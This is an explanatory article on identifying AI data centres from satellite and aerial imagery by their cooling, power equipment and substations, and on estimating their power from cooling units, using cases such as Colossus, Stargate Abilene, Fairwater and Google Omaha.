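# Detecting AI data centres from satellites by their cooling equipment, and the size below which this fails

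## Why is a data centre's cooling visible from space?

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of the largest ones, counts buildings as one data centre if they stand near each other, share a hardware owner or an operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat usually stands on the roof or on the ground beside the building, where satellites and aircraft can photograph it. Analysts use these photographs to look for data centres, follow their construction and estimate how much power they can draw.

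Published figures differ widely on how small a building can be before an outsider can no longer tell from satellite images that it holds AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, say that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts (MW) and may fail below that, but they note that this figure rests on a single analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that its database may miss many sites under 100 MW. The gap matters to anyone who hopes to use such images to check compliance with an international agreement on AI.

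### The path of the heat

A computer chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so the electricity it draws has to leave as heat. The U.S. Department of Energy (2023) says in its training slides for data-centre assessors that all IT power ends up as heat, which the operator must remove. *Calculating Total Cooling Requirements for Data Centers*, an engineering guide from the power-equipment maker APC, makes one exception, for routers that carry telephone calls. A server that draws 1,000 watts therefore gives off 1,000 watts of heat for as long as it runs.

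A data centre gives off more heat for its floor area than most buildings. Its power and cooling load per unit of area is often ten or more times that of an office building, according to *Data Centers and Telecommunication Facilities*, a chapter in the ASHRAE handbook, the standard reference for American heating and cooling engineers. AI has increased this load further. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) in a cabinet a little over 2 metres tall that takes up about half a square metre of floor. It draws over 100 kilowatts (kW), according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, while a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws 10 kW. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate of up to 130 kW for the next generation of racks and longer-term projections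 of 500 to 600 kW.

Air carries heat away poorly at that density, so AI data centres bring liquid to the chips. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes the usual cooling plant as a chain of loops. In the IT cooling loop, coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and leaves the rack warm. A heat exchanger then passes the heat, but not the coolant, to the primary cooling loop, which is usually filled with water. That water runs to a chiller, a refrigeration machine whose compressor moves heat from a cold side to a hot side. The cooled water returns towards the racks, while the heat on the hot side must still leave the building. Engineers call this last step heat rejection.

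Chillers commonly release heat in two ways. An air-cooled chiller stands outdoors and blows its heat into the air with rows of small fans. A water-cooled chiller usually stands indoors and passes its heat to another loop of water, which runs out to a cooling tower. There, under one or more large fans, some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest.

Some newer designs have no chiller and rely on dry coolers alone. A dry cooler is an outdoor coil of hot liquid with fans that blow air across it and no refrigeration. Masanet calculates that this is sufficient in outside air of up to about 40 °C if the chips tolerate coolant at 45 °C. Such designs may spread, since Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips accept water at up to 45 °C, as Zhang and colleagues note. Their fans and coils are still outside, where they can be seen from above.

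Epoch AI explains in a footnote that the cooling equipment sits outdoors because it has to expel hot air or water vapour into the atmosphere, and at the power densities of AI data centres, blowing air out of the sides of the building is not enough. Some data centres, listed by Masanet, instead send their heat into rivers, the sea, the ground or a neighbour's heating system. The standard buildings of Amazon's cloud business are another exception, with no obvious fans outside.

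Nothing in this chain from the heat exchanger outwards depends on what the chips compute, which is a weakness of the whole approach. Cooling towers also serve many conventional data centres with air-cooled racks, which look much the same from above. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) accordingly think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, though they suggest that cooling may be the key difference between data centres and other industrial buildings. Cooling can at most hint that a data centre is used for AI, when there is far more of it than a building of that size would normally need.

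### Megawatts of computing and megawatts of building

Figures for the "size" of a data centre can mean two things. IT power is the electricity that the servers, chips and network equipment can draw. Total facility power is IT power plus what cooling, power conversion and lighting draw. The ratio between them, at full capacity, is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

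A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 therefore needs 140 MW in total. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 for most operators and 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Google and Amazon. On that assumption, a Google site with the same 100 MW of IT power would need 120 MW. Mistaking total power for IT power would thus overstate IT power by 20 to 40 per cent, in addition to any error in interpreting the satellite images.

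Operators usually publish a lower number, the ordinary PUE, which compares energy use over a period such as a year. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the best liquid-cooled plants reach 1.07 to 1.08 when outside air or evaporation does all the cooling and the power equipment is very efficient. Annual averages like these include cool nights and winters, but the equipment has to cope with the hottest afternoon. The choice of cooling matters a good deal on such days. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes a figure for new campuses in Louisiana, where evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25 to 35 per cent compared with dry cooling during the grid's summer peak. A photograph shows installed equipment, which engineers size for the worst day, so the peak ratio is the one to use with images.

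Cooling capacity falls between IT power and total facility power, because power supplies and lights also give off heat. Masanet estimates that a data centre with 100 MW of peak IT capacity needs around 34,000 tons of chilling. A "ton" is a rate of cooling, and 284 tons remove 1 MW of heat, so this is about 120 MW. The figure is rough, because the margins Masanet lists (20 per cent for safety and 10 per cent for losses in the power chain) would multiply out to 132 MW. Both figures are between the 100 and 140 MW in the example above.

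### From a gigawatt campus to a one-megawatt room

The largest sites now draw about a gigawatt (1,000 MW). OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres (3.5 square kilometres) and will need about as much electricity as Seattle. Colossus 2, in Memphis, had roughly 770,000 GPUs and needed nearly 1 GW in July 2026, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026).

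Epoch AI estimates that one building at Abilene has a total facility power of about 147 MW, which would leave about 105 MW for IT at a peak PUE of 1.4. A site of similar power can also be more spread out. The Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates, whose construction the Federation of American Scientists followed, was to have 20 halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square metres.

The public databases contain fewer examples of smaller data centres. Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* page lists 58 MW of IT power for two buildings. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* page lists only 16 MW at the date of its image, but the image shows three apparently complete buildings with cooling equipment and a fourth with 17 cooling units already on its unfinished roof.

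Koopmanschap and Barten put a 10 MW facility at roughly 2,000 square metres, under a third of a soccer field. They equate such a site with the computing capacity of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Capacity per megawatt rises as chips improve, and the 16 MW at Lake Mariner already support the equivalent of 20,000 H100s. Floor area alone is a poor guide to power, since the 10 MW facility would use five times as much power per square metre as the one at Ajman.

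A 1 MW data centre fits in a room. It would hold a hundred ordinary 10 kW racks, seven or eight 130 kW racks, or about two of the projected 500 to 600 kW racks. Each generation of racks needs a smaller room for the same power but gives off just as much heat, so the cooling equipment outside stays as large as before.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the capacity of a single air-cooled chiller at a few hundred tons of cooling. If a site were cooled only by such chillers, at 300 tons each and with Masanet's safety margin, a 100 MW site would need more than a hundred of them, a 10 MW site about eleven and a 1 MW room one or two. A hundred chillers around one building are hard to overlook, but one or two on a roof could belong to another kind of building, such as a hotel.

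### What an image shows at each resolution

Most of this work uses optical images, which are made from reflected sunlight. An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 metres, so each pixel covers 100 square metres. Their images are free, and they cover most of the planet every week, according to Ai2's *AI in Satlas*. Epoch AI uses them to work out when land was cleared and when large buildings appeared.

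The Ajman site gives a rough idea of the limits of Sentinel-2 images. In one taken on 14 October 2024, the Federation of American Scientists could see the site's outline and a dark line inside it, which was enough to confirm that work had begun. It could identify the line as the start of a paved road only from a sharper image taken a month later.

Data halls, substations, rows of backup generators and blocks of cooling plant become recognisable at a resolution of 50 centimetres, but counting fans requires finer images. Epoch AI looks for images of 30 centimetres or finer when it needs to count the fans on each cooling unit for its power estimates. The Federation likewise finds the small fans of air-cooled chillers distinct only at about that resolution. The table gives the arithmetic behind this limit. The large fan in the table has the diameter that Epoch AI gives for the cooling-tower fans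 at Google's Omaha data centre, and the small fan's diameter is illustrative.

| Object | 10 m pixels | 50 cm pixels | 30 cm pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building of 2,000 m² | 20 in all | 8,000 in all | about 22,000 in all |
| Fan 5.5 m across | half a pixel wide | 11 wide | 18 wide |
| Fan 1 m across | a tenth of a pixel wide | 2 wide | 3 wide |

A 10 MW building appears in free satellite imagery as a pale patch of about twenty pixels. It can't be distinguished from a warehouse because the feature that would identify it is much smaller than a pixel.

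The Federation quotes commercial prices for sharp images from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. That is affordable for a known address, but a single pass over 10,000 square kilometres would cost about $150,000 even at the lowest price. This is one reason analysts tend to search with free images and buy sharp ones only for places they already suspect.

An image also shows what equipment is present, but not how much it is used. The Federation points out that one can count cooling towers but cannot determine how fast their fans turn. Images do sometimes contain signs that the fans are turning. On its *Meta Eagle Mountain* page, which covers a site with 133 MW of IT power, Epoch AI cites coloured motion artefacts on many of the fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that both buildings are running.

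### Clouds, gaps between images, and aircraft

Clouds and smoke block optical imagery, which the Federation considers a significant barrier over rainy regions. Satellites pass over other regions often enough, but a recent sharp image may be expensive, and archives are patchy. The Federation's published sequence for Ajman has eight images between May 2024 and November 2025, with gaps of up to five months. Such gaps hardly affect the search for a large site, because the Federation says sites usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and finished cooling plant stays in place. They can make it much harder to tell when a site was built, since xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, which would fit inside one of those gaps.

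Aircraft and drones fly below high cloud and much closer to the site than satellites. They can show details down to centimetres and photograph a building from the side, so an analyst sees walls and vents as well as the roof. In spring 2025, an aircraft sent to photograph Colossus in Memphis recorded 35 gas turbines. The Federation says xAI's permits covered 15. It thinks a purchased satellite image could have worked as well, which seems right for turbines but less certain for small fans. Drones can also carry thermal cameras, which record infrared radiation from warm surfaces. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, the company's account of its own survey, describes a 50 MW unit with cooling equipment all over its roof. All the equipment was cold, so the unit was not yet operating.

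The drawback of aircraft is that, unlike satellites, they need a state's permission to enter its airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that the states most able to run a large hidden facility are the ones that would refuse.

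## What does each type of cooling look like from above?

From above, nearly all outdoor cooling equipment at a data centre looks like a box with fans on top. Epoch AI notes that in some images the fans appear only as dark holes. Analysts tell the types apart by the number and width of the fans and by how the equipment is arranged around the building. They need to identify the type correctly because a fan on one type can remove several times as much heat as a fan of the same width on another. Epoch AI once badly overestimated the power of a Microsoft site for this reason.

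The most detailed public guide to these shapes comes from the Federation of American Scientists. It is based mainly on large American sites run by leading AI developers, and the Federation warns that fans and chillers may look different at other companies' sites or in other countries.

### Cooling towers outside, chillers inside

Most water-cooled chillers stand indoors, though the Federation notes exceptions. The visible part of such a plant is its cooling towers. Inside a tower, warm water runs down over a stack of thin sheets while a fan at the top draws air up between them. The water that doesn't evaporate collects in a basin and flows back to the chillers.

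From above, a cooling tower is a rectangular block with one or more large round openings, and the blocks usually stand side by side. Google's data centre in Red Oak, Texas, and the Switch campus in Sparks, Nevada, both have this layout. One building at Google's Omaha site releases all the heat from its cooling plant through seven towers with two fans each, and each fan is 5.5 metres across.

Fans of that size make cooling towers the easiest type to recognise. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can count the towers as they arrive. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists three at the site's second building in July 2024.

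A cooling tower alone does not show that a site is a data centre, because power stations, refineries, hospitals and large office buildings use the same towers. A tower is also easy to confuse with a large dry cooler, which can have fans just as wide but evaporates no water. On a cold or damp day, the moist air from a tower can condense into a white plume, which a dry cooler never produces. A working tower may not produce a plume on a warm, dry day, so the absence of one is only weak evidence of a dry cooler.

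### Rows of air-cooled chillers

An air-cooled chiller is a complete refrigeration machine in one outdoor box. Its compressor squeezes a refrigerant gas until it is hotter than the outside air. The gas then flows through coils in the sides of the box, where fans on top pull air across the coils and cool the gas into a liquid. The liquid becomes cold when it expands, and it chills the water that runs back into the building. The box needs little more than water pipes and a power supply, so a builder can add one after another.

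From above, an air-cooled chiller looks like a box with a grid of small fans on top, each roughly a metre across. The chillers stand in rows around the building or on its roof. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI found a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each, and concluded from experience with similar equipment that they were air-cooled chillers. SynMax quotes the developer, Crusoe, as also saying that air-cooled chillers reject the heat, and that water circulates in a closed loop. The chips at Abilene are therefore liquid-cooled, although the chillers outside are air-cooled. "Liquid cooling" in a company's announcement describes the inside of the building, so an analyst can't infer from it whether to expect cooling towers or chillers outside.

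Identifying air-cooled chillers requires sharper images than identifying cooling towers. A large chiller measures about 12 by 2.4 metres, the same length and width as a freight container. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, it covers about 24 by 5 pixels and its grid of fans blurs into a grey texture. It looks like one pale box in a row, and could equally be a backup generator, a battery or a storage container. At 30 centimetres, it covers about 40 by 8 pixels and individual fans start to become distinguishable. Even then, a few chillers could belong to an office or a hospital, though such buildings seldom have dozens.

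Careful analysts get nearly the same count of chillers. At Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers on 22 August 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 121 for 8 September. The difference is under 2 per cent, and xAI may have added two chillers between those dates or one of the counts may be slightly off.

Chillers also give some idea of how close a building is to opening, although a full set does not mean that the chips inside are running. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Building 1 had its chillers in place by 28 June 2025 and was fully operational around 26 September, about three months later. Building 3 appeared to have all its cooling and power equipment by 15 January 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that it started up in May, about four months later.

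### Dry coolers and air-cooled condensers

Air-cooled condensers and dry coolers both shed heat through a dry coil, but they carry different fluids. A dry cooler carries water, often with antifreeze, while an air-cooled condenser carries refrigerant from a compressor that stands elsewhere, usually indoors. The fluid isn't visible from above, and Epoch AI uses both names for the arrays at Colossus 2.

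This equipment is hard to classify because it can combine the wide fans of a cooling tower with the long rows of an air-cooled chiller plant. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, for example, hot water flows out to cooling "fins" on each side, where 172 fans cool it, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025). Each fan is 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, slightly wider than the fans on Google's towers in Omaha. heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"* adds that finned water pipes run beneath the fans and that the cooling takes up almost as much space as the computing hardware.

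Counting the fans helps distinguish cooling towers from dry equipment, because fan width alone is not enough. Suppose air enters a cooling tower at 25 °C and half saturated with moisture, and leaves at 30 °C and fully saturated. Each kilogram of air then picks up about 50 kilojoules of heat, most of it in the added vapour. A kilogram of air that a dry coil warms from 25 to 35 °C picks up only about 10 kilojoules. Under these conditions, a dry array has to move about five times as much air to shed the same heat, so it needs more fans. The 14 fans at the Omaha building and the 172 at Fairwater fit this pattern, although Fairwater also has more heat to shed. If a single building has well over a hundred very large fans, they are much more likely to be dry coolers or condensers than cooling towers.

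A company's description of its cooling system can mislead people about what equipment to look for. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, the chillers pass their heat to water, which then releases it through dry coils. Microsoft calls this the second largest water-cooled chiller plant on the planet, which may well be accurate, but anyone who knew only that phrase would look for cooling towers. Over 90 per cent of the site's capacity uses a closed loop that Microsoft says needs filling only once and loses no water to evaporation.

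An analyst can compare arrays of dry coolers with air-cooled chillers in a single image of Colossus 2. In January 2026 Epoch AI saw an almost complete array of large fans to the left of the building. By April that array was running, and a second one to the south, with larger fans, was about half finished. Some of the arrays are grids of 6 by 24 dry coolers. Chillers normally stand as separate boxes, while an array like this looks more like one continuous surface of fans.

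A site can have good reason to install both dry coolers and chillers, because dry coolers work without a compressor in mild weather and chillers can take over when the air is too hot. *Optimizing Data Center Cooling with Economizer and Free Cooling Strategies* (2026), a paper from the chiller maker Trane Technologies, recommends using outside air in this way whenever the weather allows. xAI may run Colossus 2 like this, or it may have bought whatever it could install soonest.

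A satellite image with a resolution of 50 centimetres is sharp enough to show a grid of wide fans, but it may not show whether they belong to a wet or dry cooling system. Even a sharper image from above may leave doubt, in which case a photograph from the side or a building permit is more useful than another satellite image.

### Containers

A container data centre packs servers, power equipment and often cooling into modules that a lorry can carry. Neither the Federation nor Epoch AI gives a visual guide to this design, since both concentrate on very large sites with permanent halls. The modules' dimensions give some idea of how they would look from above.

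A 12-metre freight container has about 28 square metres of floor, which is more than enough floor space for ten of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Together they would draw over a megawatt. Pipes, power equipment and room for technicians would take up much of the remaining space, and an actual product might hold far fewer racks.

Removing the heat from a container is harder than fitting the racks inside. A megawatt of heat needs one or two air-cooled chillers, each of which could be nearly as long as the container. The cooling would have to sit on the roof, at one end or in a separate module alongside. An overhead image might therefore show containers with fans on top, or plain containers beside modules with fans. At 50-centimetre resolution, the small fans would be as hard to make out as those on any other chiller.

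Many other objects around a data centre have the same shape. An open lot south of the car park at xAI's first Colossus site has white structures that the Federation thinks are mobile container units, probably for storage or construction. At Ajman, white temporary storage units were among the first signs of work on the site. Storage containers need no cooling or heavy power cables, and they often move between images.

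Backup generators are harder to rule out, because they stay in place and need cables too. The Federation describes them as pale and container-like, without strong visual marks. In its examples, they have no visible fans, unlike cooling units. Batteries can also come in rows of boxes, and Epoch AI watched xAI install more and more of them at Colossus 2.

Cryptocurrency mining containers are the closest match to AI containers, since they are also full of computers, turn their electricity into heat and need similar transformers. Many have fans in the walls that blow outside air straight through, a method poorly suited to the densest AI racks. These fans are almost invisible from directly overhead. Other mining containers use liquid cooling, with dry coolers on top or alongside, and from above they may look identical to containers that hold AI chips. An analyst would then need other evidence,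 such as the site's history or records of what its owner bought.

### Buildings with no obvious outdoor fans

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* notes that many Amazon data centres, including the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, have no external cooling infrastructure, the feature that analysts rely on most. It estimates that the campus has 1,037 MW of IT power, which makes it one of the largest AI sites in the world.

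AWS cools its standard buildings with outside air. Amazon says that about 90 per cent of the time, it draws air in, runs it past the servers and sends it back outside. In the hottest hours, it also uses water to cool the air that goes to the servers, which Amazon calls direct evaporative cooling. Data Centre Magazine (2025) reports that the Indiana buildings use outside air as much as possible.

Engineers call this arrangement an air-side economizer, and it doesn't require a separate box with a fan on top. Energy Star, the American government's energy-efficiency programme, describes it as part of a central air-handling system, with filters and with ducts for intake and exhaust. In very cold weather the system mixes some of the warm exhaust back into the incoming air.

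Facebook's *Cooling at Scale* (2015) describes a data centre in Prineville, Oregon, with a two-storey penthouse above the data hall. A wall of fans inside the penthouse pulls air in through a grille, and the air passes through filters on its way to the servers. From directly above, a penthouse like this looks like a raised piece of roof, and the grille would be visible only from the side.

New Carlisle seems to be a counterexample to the argument that AI racks are too dense to cool by blowing air through a building's walls. Air cooling probably works there partly because the campus uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips rather than Nvidia's densest racks. Epoch AI says a standard AWS building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, but expects the design to become less viable as density rises. Amazon is already adapting the design. In an article about its move to liquid cooling, it says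 air-based systems have been enough "until now". It has also developed an In-Row Heat Exchanger, which it says captures heat from dense AI hardware at the rack before it can spread. Its newer buildings may therefore have more equipment outside, though this may not be easy to see.

Even New Carlisle has some outdoor equipment. An Epoch AI image note describes generators and cooling still under construction around Buildings 17 and 18. The AWS design is therefore better described as having "no obvious fans" than "no outdoor equipment".

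Fairwater has a smaller example of the same problem. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) compares two neighbouring halls at the Wisconsin site. One has the large array of fans. The other, longer hall has cooling units on its sides and no large cooling surface visible from above. Microsoft says it cools the site's traditional servers with outdoor air, so the longer hall may be the separate building it uses for storage and ordinary servers. If so, the visible fans at Fairwater mark the AI hall, but New Carlisle shows that this isn't a general rule.

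Where the cooling is hidden, the building itself can still be recognisable. After a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the area and found a large stretch of cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana. This method works only when a company reuses a building design that someone has already catalogued.

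### How the cooling at Colossus changed

xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, now also known as Colossus 1, is useful practice because it had two types of cooling at once. The Federation worked through an image from 19 October 2025.

The main building is the large one in the middle, with a flat white roof. It is a former Electrolux factory that xAI converted, and it is hard to tell from its shape that it is a data centre. The Federation concedes that the building might not be identifiable without the equipment around it.

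The site had two kinds of fan equipment outdoors. The Federation identified the large rectangular blocks on the eastern side, each with several wide round fans in a row, as cooling towers. The smaller boxes to the south-west, set in neat rows with many small fans on each, were air-cooled chillers. The size and number of the fans were enough to tell the two apart, as they usually are when both appear in the same image.

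The Federation called this combination unique, but it was temporary. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* tracks the site in dated images. On 17 September 2025, some of the air-cooled chillers were gone and large cooling towers were arriving. A month later, in the image that the Federation studied, construction was still under way beside the new towers. By 11 February 2026, xAI had disconnected or removed all the air-cooled chillers, and the towers did all the cooling. Epoch AI saw no major change in an image from June.

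Speed probably explains the switch. Chillers arrive finished and need only pipes and power, which suited the very short schedule of xAI's first cluster. Cooling towers take more construction on site but use less electricity once running.

Because of the changeover, an analyst who counted the equipment in a single image from the autumn of 2025, and assumed that all of it was in use, could have included both the old cooling and its replacement. A disconnected chiller can sit in its row for weeks and look much like a working one.

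### Generators and substations

Cooling equipment is stronger evidence of a data centre when there is power equipment next to it. Epoch AI looks for backup generators and a substation, and says that these, together with cooling, distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

Backup generators keep the computers running if the main power supply fails. They are usually diesel engines in long, thin boxes, evenly spaced in a row along the side of the hall. Exhaust stacks may stick up from the boxes. The Federation tells generators from cooling units by their lack of fans, and checking for fans again takes a fairly sharp image.

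Some sites also generate their main power supply, often with gas turbines, which are larger than backup generators. At Colossus, the Federation recognised the turbines by their round exhaust stacks, with square grey air filters just to the north and mushroom-shaped caps beyond. It counted 12 turbines in the October 2025 image, fewer than the 15 that xAI's permit then allowed.

Backup generators are becoming a weaker sign at the largest sites. Operators often install enough of them to carry a data centre's full load, but Epoch AI finds that some install much less, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. Microsoft says in *Infinite scale* (2025) that the grid connection at its second Fairwater site, near Atlanta, is reliable enough that the site can do without on-site generation for its GPUs. This saves money and construction time. Other operators may make the same choice, because an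 AI training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut. Fairwater in Wisconsin, which has the same basic design, does have backup generators. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* records them as apparently complete in September 2025.

A substation lowers the voltage of the grid's supply for the data centre. In the United States it usually looks like a flat grey lot with metal frames, cables and large box-shaped transformers. A similar lot with no transformers is probably a switchyard, which reroutes power without changing its voltage. In China, substations are often inside rectangular buildings with cables coming out. The Federation says substations in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also be indoors. The cables to the data hall can run underground, so the two may be connected even if no overhead line is visible.

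A substation can appear long before anything that looks like a data centre. According to Epoch AI, Building 2 at Fairwater had a complete substation in September 2025, when the building was still only a foundation. One of the substations at Abilene dates from 2022, two years before workers cleared land for the first buildings. A new substation on open ground is therefore a reason to check the site again later, though it could just as well serve a housing estate or a factory.

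Colossus had three substations in October 2025. The local utility had marked two of them on its own satellite image, which confirmed what the Federation saw. The third was about the size of the larger of those two and was still unfinished. In February 2026 Epoch AI saw red cables running from it to the building. A finished substation may still be idle, so visible cables help show when a site can start drawing power from it.

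A data centre's power equipment need not be next door. Colossus 2, with nearly a gigawatt of IT power, had no utility power at all in mid-2026, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. It ran on an estimated 59 gas turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. An analyst who expected a working grid substation beside every large data centre would have been wrong about this one. The turbines were still easy to see from space, but the analyst would have had to link them to a building in another state.

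The combination works better than any one sign because few other buildings need all three kinds of equipment. A warehouse can have the same footprint and flat, pale roof as a data hall, but it needs loading bays for its goods, has little heat to remove and has no reason to run through a power cut. The Federation considers a large building a likely warehouse if its edges have only trucks and loading areas. A factory may well have cooling towers and a substation, but it seldom keeps enough generators to run the whole plant. Ordinary data centres have all three signs, so the combination can't distinguish them from AI data centres.

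At the Memphis sites, the equipment reveals much more than the buildings do. Colossus occupies a former factory, and Colossus 2 began as a warehouse of about a million square feet (93,000 square metres), according to SemiAnalysis. The halls kept much of their old outline while chillers, batteries and power lines appeared around them. Analysts still have to decide which equipment belongs to which building, because a substation or a row of generators may serve a neighbour.

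| Design | What stands outdoors | Fans and arrangement | Resolution needed | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chillers with cooling towers (Google Omaha) | Cooling towers; the chillers are usually indoors | A few wide fans, 5.5 m across at Omaha, on blocks in a cluster | 50 cm | Large dry coolers; towers at power stations or factories |
| Air-cooled chillers (Stargate Abilene) | Complete chillers in long boxes | Many small fans in a grid, 24 per unit at Abilene; boxes in rows | 30 cm or finer to count fans | Generators, batteries or storage containers in blurred images |
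| Dry coolers and air-cooled condensers (Fairwater, Colossus 2) | Large arrays of coils and fans | Often over a hundred wide fans, 6.1 m across at Fairwater, in long grids | 50 cm to see the grid; often a side view or permit to identify it | Cooling towers; air-cooled chillers |
| Container data centres | Modules with cooling on top, at one end or alongside | Small fans on the roof or in the walls, or on a separate unit | 30 cm or finer for roof fans; a side view for wall fans | Cryptocurrency-mining containers, generators, batteries, freight containers |
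| Outside-air cooling (standard AWS buildings) | Grilles and ducts, and little else that is obvious | No obvious fans from above | 50 cm for generators and substations; a side view for grilles | Warehouses |

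## How is power estimated from cooling equipment?

An analyst who knows a site's type of cooling can estimate its power from the number and size of the cooling units. These indicate how much heat the units can remove, and nearly all of that heat comes from electricity used by the computers. The most detailed public method is the cooling model that Epoch AI uses for its database. SemiAnalysis also has a model that uses satellite images, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, it sells the model to companies rather than publishing it, so outsiders can't check how it works.

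### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's estimate takes five steps:

1. Identify the type of equipment, because different types need different models.
2. Count the units and the fans on each unit.
3. Where the model for that type requires it, measure the diameter of the fans or the floor area of the unit.
4. Use a regression to find the cooling capacity of one unit.
5. Multiply by the number of units, then convert the total cooling capacity into IT power and total facility power.

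Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity using regressions, which are lines or curves fitted to known cases. It collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that their capacity is closely related to features visible from above. For air-cooled chillers, it predicts capacity from the number of fans. Each fan pulls air across its own stretch of coil, so a chiller with twice as many fans has roughly twice as much coil. Epoch AI uses a separate model for cooling towers, which have few fans, so the diameter of each fan matters more.

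In the last step, Epoch AI first works out the IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

It then multiplies the result by the peak PUE to get total facility power.

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat from power supplies and lights, and is between 1 and the peak PUE. Masanet's example corresponds to an overhead of about 1.2.

Suppose a site has 50 air-cooled chillers and the regression gives a cooling capacity of 2 MW for each. The site can then remove 100 MW of heat. With an overhead of 1.2, that is enough for 83 MW of IT power, and multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 117 MW of total facility power. If the analyst knew only that the overhead was between 1 and 1.4, the same chillers could support between 71 and 100 MW of IT power.

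Epoch AI uses a default peak PUE of 1.4 for operators other than hyperscalers. This is close to the average of 1.44 that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports for data centres of 30 MW and more, and to the 1.35 that SemiAnalysis uses for a typical rented data centre with Nvidia chips. Air cooling tends to have a higher peak PUE than evaporative cooling. A wrong peak PUE makes the estimate of total facility power wrong but doesn't affect the estimate of IT power, which is calculated first.

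### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

Epoch AI's worked example is the Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these numbers, the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower and 15 MW per fan.

A permit document allows a check. It states the towers' nominal capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute (about 547,000 litres). By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute make up one cooling-tower ton, and one such ton is 4,396 watts:

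144,480 / 3 = 48,160 cooling-tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = about 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 per cent. (A cooling-tower ton is a quarter larger than an ordinary ton of cooling, because a tower also has to shed the heat that the chiller's compressor adds.)

The permit gives a flow of water, though, not a measured amount of heat, so the conversion assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. If it cooled by 7 °C, the same flow would carry away about a quarter more heat. The close match therefore means that the model reproduced the towers' nominal rating from a photograph, which is still impressive.

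It is less clear how the cooling rating relates to the computers' power. Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead between 1 and 1.2 gives 175 to 210 MW of IT power for the building. But on its page about the Omaha site, Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each of the three buildings, less than half as much. Neither page explains the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for denser chips, or Epoch AI may have trusted other evidence more. The Omaha example is good evidence that the model can estimate the capacity of cooling towers, but much weaker evidence that this capacity gives the right IT power.

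### How large the errors are

Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity can be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on the operating point, which is the set of conditions, such as air temperature, water temperature and fan speed, for which a manufacturer states a machine's capacity. For example, if the coolant in a dry cooler is at 45 °C and the air is at 35 °C, the difference is 10 °C. If the air is at 25 °C, the difference is 20 °C, and the same machine can remove roughly twice as much heat. An image doesn't show the water temperature or the fan speed, so Epoch AI has to choose typical values from industry standards and specifications.

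Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases and calls its estimates for them near-perfect. In other cases it compared the model's predictions with another reference value, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and the predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference. If the model gives 100 MW, that range would put the reference value between about 85 and 130 MW.

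These results probably make the model look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI says in a footnote that the largest error was higher at first and that it then tuned the model, partly on the reference data. A model tends to do well on the sites used to tune it, so a stricter test would use other sites. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so a match can mean that both methods share an error.

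The same footnote gives a more cautious figure from Epoch AI's further analysis, which suggests that 80 per cent of the time, an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. For an estimate of 100 MW, this means an actual value between 71 and 140 MW, and one estimate in five would miss by more. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI's launch announcement for the database, describes estimating capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins", but this refers to satellite images combined with permits and hardware specifications. Someone who has only the images should expect the wider range.

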